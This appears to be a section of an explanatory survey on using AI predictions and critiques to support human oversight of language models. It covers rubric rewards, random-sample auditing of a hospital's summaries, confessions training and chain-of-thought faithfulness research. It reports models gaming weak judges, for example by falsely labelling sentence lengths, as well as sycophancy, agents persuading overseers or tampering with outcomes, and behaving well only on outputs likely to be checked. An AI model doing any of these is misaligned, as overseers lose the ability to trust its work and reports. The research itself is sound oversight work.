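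The agent can still gain by persuading the overseer that an action will turn out well, a weakness that hindsight simulation was designed to remove. If the overseer judged real outcomes instead, the agent could tamper with them. Simulated outcomes can avoid both problems if the model cannot influence the simulator's facts or errors, but the simulator must also model the world accurately. In the vault example, showing the evaluator tomorrow's video would not help, because a hacked camera would still show the diamond. The evaluator would need evidence that the system could not fake, such as a physical inspection of the diamond.

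## Using predicted judgements in human oversight

People can check only a small share of what language models write. A hospital might use a model to write 10,000 summaries of patients' notes in a month and have one doctor with a few hours to review them. Good predictions of the doctor's judgements could help the doctor spend those hours on the summaries most worth reading. But the predictions are safe to rely on only if someone keeps comparing them with the doctor's actual judgements.

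### Stretching an expert's time

*Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) studies how to train a model when an expert can judge only a few of its outputs. A second evaluator scores the rest, and the expert's comments improve that evaluator during training. In one experiment, Qwen3 8B learned to write short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 standing in for the human expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 learned to plan experiments in AI safety research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The second evaluator came from the same model as the one being trained.

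First, the expert critiques a batch of outputs and scores each from 0 to 100. The expert then compares its assessments of ten outputs with the cheaper evaluator's and writes a rubric to bring the two closer. The researchers repeat this step 10 or 20 times and keep the three rubrics whose scores best match the expert's on several hundred other outputs. They compare scores only among outputs for the same prompt, which avoids the inflated correlations that Landesberg found. The writing model trains on the resulting scores for 50 steps, then the expert scores 100 new outputs. If the expert's scores have clearly fallen, the researchers collect new critiques and rubrics; otherwise, training continues.

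Ye and Benton compared the results with direct training on the expert's scores, which raised the story scores by 39 points and the plan scores by 18. They measured

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{gain from the cheaper method}}{\text{gain from direct training}}.$$

Rubrics recovered up to 35% of the gap in both experiments, or about 14 points for stories and 6 for plans. The story experiment used about 3,000 expert judgements, roughly 50 times fewer than direct training, and the plan experiment used about 30 times fewer. At ten minutes per story, 3,000 judgements would still take 500 hours. Most of the judgements were used to choose between rubrics and check for decline.

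The rubrics helped only with stories. Without a rubric, the cheaper evaluator recovered 8% of the gap for stories. For plans, it recovered 39% without a rubric, slightly more than with one. Rewriting the rubrics later in training added little in either experiment.

Training the cheaper evaluator on the expert's critiques worked much better. For stories, it recovered about 80% of the gap with up to 20 times fewer judgements than direct training, and the whole gap with 3 times fewer. For plans, it recovered the whole gap with 10 times fewer. In the story experiment, an evaluator trained only on the expert's scores became misleading within 200 steps, while one trained only on the comments did as well as one trained on both. People cannot read and correct a trained evaluator as they can a rubric.

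A real expert would probably be less consistent than Claude Opus, and Ye and Benton ran each method only once or twice. The savings for human experts could therefore be smaller.

### Rewards that people can inspect

Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built a reward that people can read and adjust item by item. They started from Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, a long document about how the model should behave. Claude Opus 4.7 turned it into 329 rubric items, each with a definition, a scoring scale and the passage it came from. Each item covers one behaviour. For example, the researchers replaced an item on political balance with two, one for how fully a response develops left-leaning arguments and one for how fully it develops right-leaning arguments.

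The experiments used 89 of the items, mostly those where responses differed enough to be informative. A language model scores a response on each item separately, and the reward is a weighted sum of the scores. To set the initial weights, Gaebler and colleagues had the model they were about to train rank responses according to the constitution, then found the weights that best predicted its rankings. They did this with Gemma 3 12B, Qwen3 14B and GPT-OSS 20B.

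Gemma's reward had a positive weight on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), although the constitution discourages it. A single overall score could have hidden this preference. The researchers replaced the positive weight with a penalty and trained the model on responses selected with the new reward. The model's ratings of a text then depended much less on whether the user claimed to like it. This improvement extended to written arguments, although the training covered only poems and mathematical solutions.

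A judge can't identify sycophancy from one response, because praise may be deserved. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the judge remove the user's opinion from the prompt and get a new response from the model. If the model rates a poem 5 out of 5 for a user who loves it, but 3 when the user gives no opinion, the difference is evidence of sycophancy. The judge tests for discrimination in the same way, by removing details such as a person's gender. These probes need an extra response, but they show what the model does in the altered case, so nobody has to rely on a prediction.

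Separate rubric items can also keep some biases out of the reward. When the researchers added gender stereotypes to the preference data, conventional reward models passed much of the bias on to the trained model, while rubric-based rewards passed on little. The discrimination item records whether the model treats people differently, not which gender benefits, so a weight on it can't favour the stereotype.

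Like other rubrics, this one can omit criteria, and its scores depend on a fallible judge. Gaebler and colleagues selected responses from fixed sets, so they did not test whether the reward would withstand reward hacking in reinforcement learning. People can read the weights, but they still have to decide what the weights should be. Increasing the weight on helpfulness made all three models more helpful and more harmful.

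### Showing people critiques and evidence

Models can also help people judge for themselves. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022) describes an early experiment in which people looked for flaws in answers, either with or without the help of critiques written by a model. Those with critiques found more flaws, including serious ones, in about the same time. They left most of the critiques they accepted unedited, so it matters whether people can tell when a critique is wrong.

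*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers et al., 2025) tested this with 1,918 sentences from the answers of Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker classified 87.7% of them correctly, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of people working without help. But on the 280 sentences where the fact-checker was least confident, the human vote was more accurate (71.3% against 60.5%). Using the human verdicts for those sentences and the fact-checker's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. Accuracy rose to 91.3% when people could also see the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found.

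Showing people the fact-checker's verdict was less useful. People who saw the verdict with the fact-checker's reasoning or confidence did worse than unassisted people on the sentences the fact-checker had got wrong. Evidence alone helped when the fact-checker was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. After participants had gained experience, however, evidence no longer significantly improved their accuracy, and seeing the verdict, reasoning and confidence together reduced it.

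*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found much smaller gains on a wider range of questions, including science, long documents and deception detection. Combining human answers with GPT-5-mini's based on confidence raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. GPT-5-mini was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to which questions needed a person. Showing people the model's two most likely answers helped mainly when the model was right, and did not significantly help them catch its mistakes.

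### Predicting first, then checking a random sample

A model could state the judgement it expects on each criterion before a person judges some of its work. The procedure below illustrates this for the hospital's 10,000 summaries, using invented numbers.

1. The model writes each summary. For every criterion, it records whether it expects the doctor to pass the summary and, separately, whether it believes the summary meets the criterion.
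2. A computer picks 200 summaries at random.
3. The doctor reads each one alongside the full notes and judges every criterion without seeing the model's predictions.
4. The hospital compares the doctor's verdicts with the predictions and uses the differences to correct its estimate for the other 9,800 summaries.
5. The doctor looks again at the cases where they disagree, and the hospital improves the rubric or the model's instructions. The next month it draws a new sample.

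Suppose the verdicts on faithfulness in the sample are as follows.

| | Doctor passes | Doctor fails |
|---|---|---|
| Model predicts a pass | 156 | 14 |
| Model predicts a fail | 4 | 26 |

The model predicted 170 passes and the doctor gave 160, so the model was too optimistic by five percentage points. If it predicted passes for 84% of the other summaries, the corrected estimate is 79%. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the general formula,

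$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_i - Y_i),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of predicted passes among the unchecked summaries and $m$ is the number the doctor checked. $\hat{Y}_i$ is the prediction for a checked summary and $Y_i$ is the doctor's verdict, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. In this example the 95% margin of error is about 4.2 points. The doctor's 200 verdicts alone would give a margin of about 5.5 points, and matching the smaller margin without predictions would take about 350 verdicts.

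The correction works only if the sample is random, because the errors in the sample have to represent those in the unchecked summaries. If the doctor read only the summaries that the model expected to fail, the doctor would confirm most of those failures but never see the unfaithful summaries that the model expected to pass. At the rate in the table, the unchecked summaries would include about 680 of these. The selection also has to be unpredictable, because a model that could tell which summaries the doctor would read could be careful with only those.

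The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) simulated studies that use a model's scores to compare groups of outputs. For many common measures of agreement, the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist was highest when the model agreed almost perfectly with people. A model can agree closely with people and still slightly favour one group, and with enough scores that bias can look like a real difference.

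The doctor should judge first because seeing the prediction can change the verdict that is meant to test it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 people label texts in tasks with more than one reasonable answer. People who saw a model's suggested labels often adopted them. They worked no faster but felt more confident, and the model appeared more accurate when scored against their labels. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), expert pathologists also moved their estimates towards an AI system's after seeing it, and did so more under time pressure.

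When the model and the doctor disagree, the model may have missed an invented diagnosis, or the doctor may have overlooked an entry on page 40 that supports a diagnosis. The doctor may also have failed a summary for rounding a dose, which the rubric doesn't cover. That disagreement reveals an unstated criterion, which the hospital can add to the rubric.

The model answers two questions in the first step because an accurate prediction of the doctor's verdict includes the doctor's mistakes. If the model believes that a summary omits an allergy but expects the doctor to pass it, the doctor should read that summary even if it isn't in the random sample. The estimate must exclude verdicts on these extra summaries, because the summaries were chosen because of the model's doubts rather than at random.

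OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method similar to asking the second question. After answering, a version of GPT-5 Thinking lists the instructions its answer should have followed and reports whether it followed each one. Training rewards this report only for honesty, and the report never affects the reward for the answer. Without that separation, a model could get a higher reward by hiding its faults. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, the model broke an instruction and failed to report it in 4.4% of cases on average.

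In one task, the model had to write a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It fooled a weak judge by putting "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths, but stated in its report that it had not met the requirement. The same judge scored the reports, yet they became more accurate during training. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* that this is because admitting a fault and pointing to the evidence is easier than inventing a convincing denial. Most of the failures came from genuine confusion, which this kind of training can't easily fix. Barak, Wu and colleagues also warn that a model may honestly answer the questions people ask without revealing problems that nobody thought to ask about.

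### Helping people predict the model

People can also oversee a model better when they can predict its output. Suppose a doctor mentions a suspected diagnosis when asking a model for a summary. If the doctor knew that the summary would have been different without that mention, they would trust it less as independent evidence. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, trained models to write reasoning that lets an observer make such predictions.

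The main experiments use multiple-choice questions with an added cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. The model answers each question with and without the cue. Another language model, the observer, reads the reasoning from the version with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without it. If the prediction is wrong, the first model has up to ten attempts to rewrite its reasoning to be open about whether the cue affected its answer. Training makes the successful reasoning more likely and the misleading reasoning less likely, and the process repeats for several rounds.

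They score the observer with

$$\text{G-mean} = \sqrt{\text{recall} \times \text{specificity}}.$$

Recall is the share of influenced answers that the observer detects, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it correctly identifies. An observer that never flags an answer as influenced by the cue has a recall of 0 and therefore scores 0. Training raised the score by about 35 points for GPT-OSS-120B on general-knowledge questions. On problems about whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87%, with a false-alarm rate below 3%.

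The trained model can still follow the cue. In one example, a user asks whether it was wrong to eat a donut that their husband was saving, and says they think it wasn't. Before training, GPT-OSS-120B agreed and called the act minor. After training, it reasoned that the act was wrong, stated that it would adjust its answer to the user's opinion, and agreed with the user. The answer is just as sycophantic, but a person reading the reasoning can see why the model gave it.

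The method worked much less well beyond planted cues. When a language model wrote varied follow-up questions, training improved the observer's accuracy by only about 2 points. On two of four sets of problems, even this gain came from more predictable answers rather than more informative reasoning. The method also helped less with cues against an answer, such as a note marking it as incorrect. Qwen3-235B's score rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, compared with 34% to 72% on cues that favoured an answer. Hase and Potts found no transfer between planted cues and the more varied questions.

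In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) obtained broader results by training models on behaviour from ordinary conversations. They had an AI agent look for odd responses and edit the prompts to find the causes. For instance, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. When the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in one of 30. The researchers then trained models to predict whether such an edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved on new conversations and also on planted cues, which the training had not targeted.

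A different model trained on the same data made equally good predictions, so Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that the models were using special access to their own workings. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) did find that models have an advantage in explaining themselves, so the question remains open.

Karvonen and colleagues tested explanations from models trained to explain their behaviour in their own words. Other models used the explanations to predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weaker models but misled stronger ones, because they often contained specific, confident claims that were wrong. A hospital that wanted to use such explanations would therefore need to test whether they improve its own doctors' predictions.
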